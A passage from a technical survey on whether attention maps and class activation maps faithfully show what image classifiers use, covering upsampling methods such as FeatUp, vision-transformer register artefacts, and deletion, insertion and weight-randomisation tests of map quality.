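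For each training photograph, the researchers multiply it by the map for the predicted class and run the classifier again. Training rewards maps that preserve the prediction and penalizes highlighted areas that are large or ragged. Training takes eight passes through the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, but afterwards each map needs only one run of the classifier. The masking methods in the comparison needed between 512 and 8,000 runs.

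Ntrougkas and colleagues then kept only the top 15% of pixels. In VGG-16, the class probability fell by an average of 73.29% with their method and 84.15% with Grad-CAM. In ResNet-50, the drops were nearly equal, at 78.58% and 78.61%.

Combining two layers gave better results on this test than using one or three. With one, two and three layers, the average fall (lower is better) was 74.19%, 71.94% and 73.29% in VGG-16, and 79.59%, 77.95% and 78.58% in ResNet-50. The third layer added was the earliest, and the researchers attribute the slightly worse result to noise in early feature maps. On VGG-16, they also tried feature maps from just before the pooling steps, which doubled the resolution of the finished map to 56 × 56 but increased the average fall to 77.05%.

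The classifier's responses shape these maps, so their detail isn't simply copied from edges. However, the small network learns which masks usually preserve a prediction, and these may not show what the classifier used in a particular photograph. The outline of a padlock-shaped mask might also help the classifier recognize a padlock.

### Networks with a fine last grid

Another option is to change the classifier so that its last grid is fine. In *Top-Down Networks*, Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues reverse the usual fine-to-coarse order of grids. Their networks start with a small, blurred copy of the image, then enlarge the grid and mix in a sharper copy at each stage. The last convolutional layer has as many cells as the image has pixels, so its Grad-CAM map needs no enlargement.

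Accuracy was about the same as for ordinary networks on three sets of very small images. One network grew from 970,000 parameters to 3.4 million, though another grew only from 468,000 to 528,000. The main drawback is that large grids late in the network take a lot of memory and computation, especially with bigger images such as those in ImageNet.

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, more of the highlighted area lay on the object than in maps from ordinary networks. The maps covered slightly less of the clothing, but this may be correct, since a network doesn't need to use a whole shirt to recognize it.

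Here the fine detail does belong to the model. If the network averages its last grid to get the class scores, as CAM requires, the fine map accounts for the whole score. But each cell also holds information from the blurred copies, which is drawn from a wide area, so a bright cell on a dog's spot may partly depend on the grass around the dog. The design also doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

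### Learned upsampling of features

A different group of methods sharpens the feature maps before anyone computes an attention map from them. *FeatUp* (2024) introduced two versions. One is a filter that computes the features at each pixel as a weighted average of nearby coarse features. With $q$ for a coarse position near pixel $p$, the upsampled value for channel $k$ is

$$\tilde{A}^k_p = \sum_q a_{pq}\, A^k_q$$

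The weight $a_{pq}$ is larger if the two positions are close together and have similar colours in the photograph. A small trained network computes the similarity. This weighting makes the features change abruptly where the colours do, so the edges are crisp.

If the channel weights $w_k$ of the class activation map stay fixed, the upsampled map is

$$\sum_k w_k \tilde{A}^k_p = \sum_q a_{pq} \sum_k w_k A^k_q = \sum_q a_{pq}\, M_q$$

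where $M$ is the ordinary coarse map. Sharpening all the features first gives the same result as sharpening the finished map. For a given photograph, the only information about the network's response is the coarse map, and everything finer comes from the image.

Suppose one coarse cell, half dog and half grass, has the value 1, and its neighbour, all grass, has the value 0. The filter gives the dog pixels values near 1 and the grass pixels values near 0, because the grass in the first cell resembles the grass in the second. It produces the same sharp map whether the network responded to the dog or to the trampled grass around its paws, and in the second case the map is wrong.

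The second version of FeatUp gathers more information from the model by computing coarse features for slightly shifted, flipped and cropped copies of the photograph. A small network, fitted to this one photograph, then learns fine features that reproduce all the coarse ones when shrunk. A shift of a few pixels changes what falls into each cell, so the copies contain information about where the model responds. But the small network also receives the colour of every pixel, so it can use the colours to fill in detail that the copies don't determine. In sample pictures, including the colours made the features much sharper.

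*FeatUp* tested class activation maps from a vision transformer by keeping the top half of the pixels in 2,000 photographs and blurring the rest.

| Method | Average fall in class probability |
|---|---|
| Original 14 × 14 features | 10.69% |
| Bilinear interpolation | 10.24% |
| Filter using the image's colours directly | 10.04% |
| Filter with a trained measure of similarity | 9.83% |
| Network fitted to each photograph | 8.84% |
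| Larger input image | 13.66% |

The filter improves on bilinear interpolation by 0.41 points, and about half of that gain remains when the filter uses the image's colours directly. The version fitted to each photograph does clearly better, possibly because of the shifted copies. Using a larger input image, which is similar to the CAMERAS approach but with a single size, made the maps worse, at least for this transformer.

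Most of the later upsamplers are made for large general-purpose image models, whose feature grids are 14 or 16 times coarser than the image. *AnyUp* (2025) works with models it was not trained on. In one test, *JAFAR* produced sharper Grad-CAM maps from a transformer's 14 × 14 features, while two older upsamplers failed to give meaningful maps.

*NAF* (2025) mixes nearby coarse features with weights that depend only on the photograph. *Upsample Anything* (2025) shrinks the photograph, finds the filter that best restores its colours, and applies this filter to the features. Because the filter depends only on the photograph, an untrained model would get the same outlines as a trained one.

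*PixelUp* (2026) argues that older filters of this kind follow texture and colour rather than content. *AnchorUp* (2026) starts from plain interpolation and learns only a correction. The correction is concentrated on outlines, whiskers and fur and is nearly flat over the background, so interpolation already supplies most of the feature map. Learned upsamplers typically try to predict the features the model would produce at full resolution. These predictions are useful for outlining objects, but an explanation based on them does not record what the model computed for the photograph.

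### Telling the model's evidence from edges in the image

Jalwana and colleagues argue that sharpening a map with outside information makes it depend less on the model. A common test of this dependence is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and see whether the map changes. Englebert and colleagues ran this test to rule out that Poly-CAM was just detecting edges, and the maps changed. But randomizing the last layer changes the coarse map, so the combined map would change even if all its fine detail came from edges.

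A stricter control would keep the trained network's late map and take the early maps from an untrained copy. If this combined map scores as well as the real one, the trained early layers add nothing beyond what random filters pick up from the image. For learned upsampling, the equivalent control is a filter that uses only the image's colours, as in the *FeatUp* table. Only the improvement over such a control can count as detail from the model.

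The test should also compare pixels within the same late-layer cell. Most masking tests rank pixels across the whole image, so a map can score well just by having the right coarse regions. Blurring a quarter of the pixels inside each highlighted cell removes that advantage. If blurring the quarter that the map ranks highest lowers the class score more than blurring the quarter with the strongest edges, the map's fine detail contains information about the network that the edges don't.

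This comparison would be especially useful where the evidence is an edge. In one X-ray, Englebert and colleagues found that Poly-CAM closely marked a bone fragment and the broken surface of the bone, while an ordinary class activation map covered a large area around them. The sharper map would probably help a doctor more, but an edge filter might have marked the same places, because the fracture is a set of sharp edges inside the region that the coarse map had already highlighted.

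## Why a highlighted region need not have decided the output

An attention map can highlight a region that had little effect on the output. Some of the reasons apply to trained attention and others to class activation maps, and increasing the map's resolution removes none of them.

### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose a network uses trained attention to average its cells, as the network of Jetley and colleagues does, and a linear layer then computes the class scores. Write $a_i$ for the attention weight of cell $i$, $z_i$ for its list of channel values and $w^c$ for the linear layer's weights for class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the score is

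$$S^c = \sum_i a_i \,\langle w^c, z_i\rangle$$

The term in angle brackets is the cell's evidence for the class. The cell's contribution to the score is its attention weight multiplied by this evidence, but a heatmap of the weights leaves out the evidence. The table gives invented values for two cells.

| | Attention weight | Evidence for "dog" | Contribution to "dog" | Evidence for "cat" | Contribution to "cat" |
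|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Cell B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

The network classifies the image as a dog, with a score of 0.67 against 0.55 for cat. Nearly all of the dog score comes from cell B, but the heatmap is red at cell A, which is stronger evidence for a cat than for a dog.

Class activation maps avoid this problem on networks where the method is exact, because each value in the map is a product of weight and evidence. On other networks, Grad-CAM only approximates that product.

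Researchers first worked this out for language models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a 2018 model whose very high weights on punctuation and on the markers between passages had puzzled people. The vectors those weights multiplied were small, so little information came from those positions. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between the weight and the size of the vector was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) makes the same argument about a vision transformer for driving, where a heavily weighted image patch can add almost nothing.

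Size is not enough either, because two large lists can point in opposite directions and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include a third factor. If position $j$ supplies the vector $v_j$ and the layer's output at position $i$ is $o_i$, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

These contributions add up to one, and a negative value means that the position works against the output. The researchers tested several measures on four language models by removing words in the order each measure gave and recording how much the predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying the words that mattered, and the full product was the best. However, the product describes only the output of one attention layer, and later layers may not use all of it.

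### Paths around the attention module

In the network of Jetley and colleagues, the classifier receives only the weighted averages. In most designs, features can also reach the classifier without being weighted. When CBAM sits inside a ResNet block, for example, the shortcut adds the block's input back after the weighting. If a cell enters the block with the value 5 and the block computes 1 to add to it, the output is $5 + a$, where $a$ is the attention weight applied to the 1. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0 turns the cell from red to blue on the heatmap but changes its value only from 6 to 5.

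The ultrasound classifier of Schlemper and colleagues used a plain average of the final grid alongside the gated layers, so it could draw on a location that every gate had suppressed. In an Attention U-Net, the gates control only the skip connections, and every part of the scan also reaches the output through the coarse layers at the bottom.

Because of these routes, a low attention weight is poor evidence that the network ignored a location. Grad-CAM is less affected because its gradient covers every route from the chosen layer to the output. It misses a route only if the chosen layer is inside a block, where the shortcut bypasses that layer.

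### Highlights where the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier that cannot use the bottom of the image, so part of the correct map is known in advance. They removed the last pooling layer from a VGG-16, which leaves a final grid of 14 × 14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer. The top five rows are still connected, and their receptive fields extend well down the image, so the network can use the upper 170 rows of pixels. The remaining 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

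After training on ImageNet, this network was right on its first guess for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. It is therefore a reasonably normal classifier. For the test, the researchers made 100 composites, each with one animal in the visible part and the lower part of a second photograph of the same species in the invisible strip. They also generated 100 pictures of one animal stacked on another. They measured how much of each enlarged map $\Lambda$ fell in the strip:

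$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}}\rVert}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert}$$

The bars stand for the square root of the summed squares. The correct value is 0, and a completely uniform map would score 0.49.

| Method | Composites | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
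| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM choose each channel's weight without gradients. Score-CAM masks the image and Ablation-CAM switches the channel off, and each then runs the network again. They did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so noisy gradients cannot be the main cause. All the failing methods use a single weight for the whole channel. Suppose a channel has the value 4 in both an upper and a lower cell, and the classifier multiplies the upper one by 1 and the lower one by 0. The average weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. HiResCAM, which uses each cell's own gradient, gives 4 and 0.

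Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a much simpler network with random, untrained weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ kernels, a pooling layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

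Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the cell, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the grid sizes before and after pooling, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. Every patch that isn't black therefore has a positive expected value, including those in the ignored half.

The trained network is better evidence than the theorem, which is weaker than it sounds. Random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value is zero before the final ReLU and becomes positive only because the ReLU discards the negative values.

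This error occurs only when the classifier weights positions differently. Grad-CAM's map from the last layer of a standard ResNet avoids it because the classifier gives each channel the same weight at every position. An ordinary VGG-16 has no blocked rows, but its weights vary by position, so milder errors of this kind are likely. The error can also hide a region the network used. In a photograph from Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM suggested that the model had recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed.

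HiResCAM has its own problem on the blocked network. Its map is zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, which cover 61% of the picture after enlargement. But more than half of that area lies within the receptive fields of the upper cells, so it could still affect the output. If an animal's legs in the middle of the picture had decided the output, the map would be blue over the legs and red somewhere above them. The map correctly identifies which cells contributed but not which pixels, because the convolutions had already carried information from lower pixels into the upper cells. Trained attention has the same weakness.

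### Background patches used as storage

Self-attention can move evidence far from its source, most clearly in vision transformers. Many of these models have an extra position, the class token, which collects information for the answer. The usual attention map shows how much weight this token gives to each image patch. In many large models, these maps have isolated bright spots on plain background such as sky.

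Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to patches whose values were about ten times larger than normal. These outliers made up 2.4% of patches in the largest DINOv2 model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the values of individual patches to find out what information they contained.

| Task | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
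| Where in the image is the patch? | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Which type of aircraft does the image show? | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

The outliers had lost much of their local content and held a summary of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model stores this summary in patches that add nothing to what their neighbours show. When they trained models with registers, which are a few extra positions that belong to no part of the image, the outliers disappeared and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the same outliers in a model with 7 billion parameters, where registers also removed them.

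A bright spot on the sky is faithful in the sense that the model does take information from that patch, but the sky is not evidence for the answer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that the location is arbitrary. In one model, fewer than ten neurons produced the outliers. By copying these neurons' activations to other patches, the researchers could move the attention peak anywhere in the image, and in one picture they arranged the outliers in the shape of a heart. Accuracy depended on the stored information but not on its place in the picture. When the researchers moved the activations out of the image into an empty extra position, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, and when they deleted the activations, it fell by about 20%.

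Storage does not explain every stray highlight. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports bright spots in attention maps at patches with values of normal size. It also reports outliers in small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers to large models.

Ordinary convolutional networks do not seem to store information this way. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared the two kinds of network by finding, for each image, the cell or patch that best matched the network's summary of the whole picture and checking whether it lay inside the box around the object. It did in 68.4% of images for a ResNet and 42.7% for a vision transformer. With two other training methods, the transformer trailed by 25.8 and 14.1 percentage points. The ResNets had no outliers. Outliers would also be less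 useful to a convolutional network, because it would have to pass the information to the storage cell and back through many small kernels.

Registers removed the transformer's outliers in this comparison but left its score at 41.5%, so the outliers are only part of the problem. Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to self-attention mixing information between patches. Blacking out the half of the patches that best matched the summary barely affected the transformer's accuracy, so the information in those patches must have come mainly from elsewhere. In a smaller transformer, limiting self-attention to small windows raised the share of matches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

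Baxevanakis and colleagues also found outliers in transformers that shrink their grids between layers, as convolutional networks do, but these outliers held different information. In one such transformer, PVT, outliers were worse than ordinary patches for recognizing the image (63.5% against 69.3%), so they were not storing a useful summary of it. *Mamba-R* (2024) reports similar artefacts in Vision Mamba, which passes information along a sequence of patches without self-attention.

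Among convolutional designs, those with non-local blocks and the U-Nets of image generators are the most likely to develop storage cells, because their self-attention can fill and read such a cell directly. The ResNets that Shi and colleagues tested had no self-attention between their convolutional layers, so the comparison doesn't show whether designs with self-attention develop storage cells.

### Different attention, same prediction

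The best-known dispute about trained attention began with text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes a classifier that put much of its attention on the word "waste" in a negative film review. This does not show that "waste" decided the output, because Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, which emphasized "was", that gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

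For each text, they then searched systematically for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In many cases the two sets of weights had almost nothing in common. The main exception was a task with hospital records, where a few words identify patients with diabetes. For those patients, changing the attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be taken to show what was responsible for it.

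Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and picked new weights for each text, so no trained network had produced these alternatives. Such alternatives are also easy to find when the output is a single number and the weight can be spread over the 179 words of an average film review.

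Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, though attention differed less than before. They then gave several sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. However, the test shows that the weights are useful to another network, not that the first network relied on those words.

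*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) resolves part of the dispute with algebra. If two words have identical lists of values, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the weighted average. The paper removes every component of the weights that has no effect on this average, so two sets of weights that produce the same average become identical.

The algebra carries over to images, and there it depends on the resolution of the map. Suppose softmax attention averages a grid of $N$ cells with $C$ channels. Another map gives exactly the same average if its weights satisfy $C$ equations, one per channel, and add up to one:

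$$\sum_i a_i z_i = g, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

A 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, as in the last layers of VGG-16, gives 513 equations for 196 weights, so usually only one map fits. A 56 × 56 grid with 256 channels gives 257 equations for 3,136 weights, so infinitely many maps give the same result. The network's output therefore constrains the finer map much less, even though that map looks more precise.

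Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with equal weights also works well for vision models. They argue that attention cannot explain much in a network that works just as well without it. By that standard, the shared attention map in Cao and colleagues' object detector explains little, because weighting every cell equally preserved most of the gain. An answer about a photograph can also have several good explanations, since a dog may be recognizable from either its head or its legs.

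The shuffling result is harder to transfer to convolutional vision models. Jain and Wallace suspected that it arose partly because, in their text networks, each word's list of values also depended on the rest of the sentence. On film reviews, the rank correlation between each word's attention weight and its gradient was 0.37 in these networks but 0.65 in a simple network that processed each word separately. On one question-answering task, the figures were 0.17 and 0.84. Convolutions mix only neighbouring cells, so early layers should behave more like the simple network and late layers more like the networks that mix words. Jain and Wallace thought that convolutional networks might do better if designed with care.

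These experiments do not apply directly to class activation maps, which have no weights that the network uses and a researcher could swap. However, *AnswerMap* (2026) raises the same doubt about attention weights in a current system. It asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, to point at described objects, and compared its answers with its attention maps. Even in the best layer, the place where the model pointed had a higher value on the map than a random place only 38% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

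### Location without content

Suppose a map correctly shows that a classifier recognized a dog by its head. The classifier may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the nose. A class activation map does not distinguish between these, because it adds up all the weighted channels at each cell. If one classifier has an ear-shape channel with value 3 and weight 2, the cell's value is 6. If another has a fur channel with value 2 and weight 3, the cell's value is also 6. The maps are identical, but the two classifiers would classify a bronze statue of a dog differently.

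Summing over channels can also hide a cell. If one channel adds 6 to the score for "dog" and another subtracts 6, the cell's value is 0 and it looks irrelevant. Trained attention gives less information about the channels, because a cell's weight does not depend on which of them made the cell useful.

A map doesn't show how regions work together either. Suppose a network's score for "dog" depends on a head and a collar, each with the value 1 when visible and 0 when covered, and the network outputs "dog" if the score is above 0.5. The table compares two ways of combining these values into a score. Each region's map value is the gradient of the score with respect to the region's value, multiplied by that value, as in HiResCAM.

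| Score for "dog" | Map value at head | Map value at collar | Score with both visible | Score with one covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head + collar | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(head + collar − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks give the same map, but in the top row either region is enough for the answer, while in the bottom row the network needs both. The heatmap therefore can't show whether the classifier would still recognize the dog without its collar.

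Covering one region at a time distinguishes these two networks but can mislead in another way. The network in the top row still answers "dog" whichever region is covered, so each region looks unnecessary on its own. *AnswerMap* gives this as a reason to show the model strips of the image in isolation, which tests whether a region is sufficient rather than necessary. That test would also fail for the network in the bottom row, because neither the head nor the collar produces the answer alone.

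## Testing maps against the model, and what the tests found

Covering one region of an image tests only one part of a map. To test the whole map, researchers can cover the image piece by piece, in the order the map ranks the pieces, and measure how the model's output changes. They can also check whether the map changes when they randomise the network's weights, test it on images built to contain known evidence, or compare it with areas that people have marked. A useless map can score well on any of these tests, so the results mean little without suitable controls.

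### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test ranks the pixels by their value on the map, removes them from the top of the ranking down, and records the probability $P$ of the predicted class $c$ along the way. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order. Write $x_{-f}$ for the image without its top-ranked fraction $f$, and $x_{+f}$ for an empty image with only that fraction restored. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

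$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{-f})\,df \qquad\qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{+f})\,df$$

A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Researchers can't remove a pixel without replacing it, so they use black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. Ordinary training photographs rarely contain blacked-out patches, so the network's predicted probability may fall because the altered image is unlike those photographs rather than because the evidence is gone.

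*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. Its 64 × 64 pixel images show silicon wafers with the faulty chips marked, and a network has to name the pattern of faults, such as a scratch or a ring around the edge. The study used Grad-CAM for three networks: a ResNet-18 with CBAM, a DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network without attention) and the transformer Swin-Tiny. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with a class token, it used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers.

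They also tested RISE, a method that treats the network as a black box. It covers the image with 4,000 random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. The table shows deletion scores on 198 wafers, where lower is better.

| Network and map | Map's order, black fill | Random order, black fill | RISE, black fill | Map's order, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
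| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

With black fill, the Grad-CAM maps of the two convolutional networks were no better than a random order. This is plausible given the ResNet's maps, which showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the pattern of faults. The blob looked more varied than it was when laid over the wafer, because the wafer showed through. Both networks still had an accuracy of about 90% averaged over the classes.

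RISE found pixels that mattered in all four networks, so the fault lay with the Grad-CAM maps rather than the networks. RISE has an advantage in this test, though, because it makes its maps by blacking out parts of the image, which is also how the test scores them.

Blurring moved ViT-Tiny's map from best to nearly worst and made the ResNet's the best of the four. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of faults leaves a smudge the network can still recognise, which penalises a map that has found exactly the right cluster. Black is a more natural replacement for wafers, where it already represents empty background, but photographs have no such neutral value. Jia and colleagues therefore treat a faithfulness score as a property of the network, the map and the replacement together, which seems right.

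### How a coarse map scores on a pixel test

The deletion test ranks single pixels, but a coarse map gives one value to a whole block of them. It is possible to work out what this costs in a simple case. Suppose the evidence is one small spot, and the class probability drops from 1 to 0 when the spot disappears. The deletion score then equals the fraction of the image removed before the spot goes. If a map of $N$ cells ranks the right cell first but the order of pixels within the cell is arbitrary, the spot disappears on average halfway through that cell:

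$$\text{deletion} \approx \frac{1}{2N}$$

That gives 0.0026 for a 14 × 14 grid, 0.010 for 7 × 7 and 0.125 for 2 × 2, while a random order gives 0.5. An ordinary coarse map can therefore score almost as well as a sharper one on this test. Even a perfect pixel map could improve on the 14 × 14 map by only 0.0026. Fine detail would matter more if the evidence were scattered over many cells.

Coarse grids were probably not the main cause of the poor scores on the wafers, although Jia and colleagues partly blame them. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 × 2 cells, and the standard ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink an image by the same factor. But even a 2 × 2 map could have scored far below 0.44 on a compact defect if it had reliably highlighted the right quarter. In the same study, Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, whose grid has 16 × 16 cells, scored 0.492, about the same as chance.

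Random order is also a weak control because removing scattered pixels damages fine texture all over an image, while removing a compact blob leaves the rest intact. The two can therefore have different effects even if the blob is in the wrong place. A fairer control keeps the shape of the map but changes its position, by shifting it sideways or using the map from another image. If this control scores as well as the original map, the original's position carried no information.

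### Randomising the weights

Englebert and colleagues ran the weight-randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) on Poly-CAM. The test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. If a map hardly changes during this process, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

Grad-CAM maps and plain gradients changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels but discards negative values at every ReLU, produced nearly the same outlines regardless of the weights. Guided Grad-CAM also failed the test. It multiplies a Grad-CAM map by those outlines to get pixel-level detail, so much of the detail it adds would look the same for an untrained network.

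In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on test images. Its Grad-CAM maps became more broken up, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge how much they had changed. For two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the original and new map values had fallen to about zero almost immediately, because positive and negative values had switched places.

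Measuring the change is harder than it sounds. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps window by window. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero too. This counts as a large change, and a large change counts as a pass. Random noise therefore gets almost the best possible result, and noisy gradient maps benefit for the same reason.

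Coarse maps have the opposite problem. An enlarged 7 × 7 map is nearly flat within most small windows, so the variances are tiny and the factor approaches $C/C = 1$, even if the two maps are unrelated. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that coarse maps stay structurally more similar after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues' results also show this effect. On one large network, Grad-CAM's maps stayed as structurally similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

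Maps may also be right to stay similar after randomisation, because the network can still depend on many of the same features. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything after layer 12 of a VGG-16, the maps still left out lakes, grass and other plain surfaces. The untouched early layers barely respond to such surfaces, so the later layers can make little use of those surfaces, whatever their weights. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 should hardly change a faithful map, since the shortcuts carried the features past that layer and the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones.

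The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed in this setup. Binder and colleagues found that it beat plain gradients on a test that covers parts of the image, but did worse when the weights were random.

Randomising the weights can reveal that a map doesn't depend on the network, but it is a bad way to rank maps that do. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the test, but because of Binder and colleagues' criticism it replaces structural similarity with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions.

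### A coarse map that did well

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, ran the deletion and insertion tests on a small convolutional network with channel and spatial attention. The network has 298,470 parameters and recognises 38 hand signs with an accuracy of 96.37%. They computed Grad-CAM maps of 14 × 14 cells and tested them on 200 photographs, blurring the hidden parts of each image instead of blacking them out.

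| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order on both tests. The random order scored 0.211 on deletion here, better than any of the native maps scored on the wafers, so a deletion score cannot be interpreted without the random-order score for the same network.

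The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper and were more tightly confined to the fingers than the Grad-CAM maps, but they did worse on the test. Multiplying the photographs by the Grad-CAM++ maps cut the network's confidence by 97% on average, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM. The network evidently used more of the hand than the Grad-CAM++ maps included.

When Ahmed and Syfullah randomised the last stage and the classifier, the maps became almost uniform. They show this in pictures, without a similarity score. A large change was expected because the maps come from that last stage, but at least they did not become edge outlines.

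A stricter control would have used the map from a different photograph. Hands probably appear in similar places in many of the pictures, so a blob in the usual place might score well without being specific to the image. The maps were also too coarse to explain the network's most common mistake, confusing two signs that differ by less than a cell. The maps for the right and wrong signs highlighted the same fist and thumb.

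### Images with known evidence

Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, but researchers can design the images or the network so that part of the correct map is known. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with their classifier that could not use the bottom of the picture.

Domeniconi and colleagues pasted small shapes onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes were filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Colour, size, angle and position were random, and all six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images, so their decisions must have come from the shapes. A map that highlights the crowd is therefore wrong.

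The researchers used these images to test the usual scores for judging maps, which don't require a known correct map. They ran ten ways of making maps on four networks, measured how closely each map matched the pixels of the shape, and checked which scores agreed with that measurement.

Average drop, a popular score, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. An older combined score, ADCC, adds two measures meant to prevent this. Complexity is the average value of the map, which should be low. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image, which should be high. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, so one bad result should lower the whole score.

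Domeniconi and colleagues got around it with a map they call HalfCAM. Every pixel has the value 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map mostly just darkens it, and a network can usually still recognise a darkened dog. Take an average drop of 0.1. The complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 if the two odd pixels stay where they are. The combined score is then

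$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1-0.5} + \frac{1}{1-0.1}} \approx 0.73$$

HalfCAM, a map that contains no information, scored about as well as real maps on both average drop and ADCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

Their replacement, ARCC, swaps average drop for a test called ROAD. ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and fills the holes with a noisy blend of their surroundings. The score is the average difference in class probability between the two orders:

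$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

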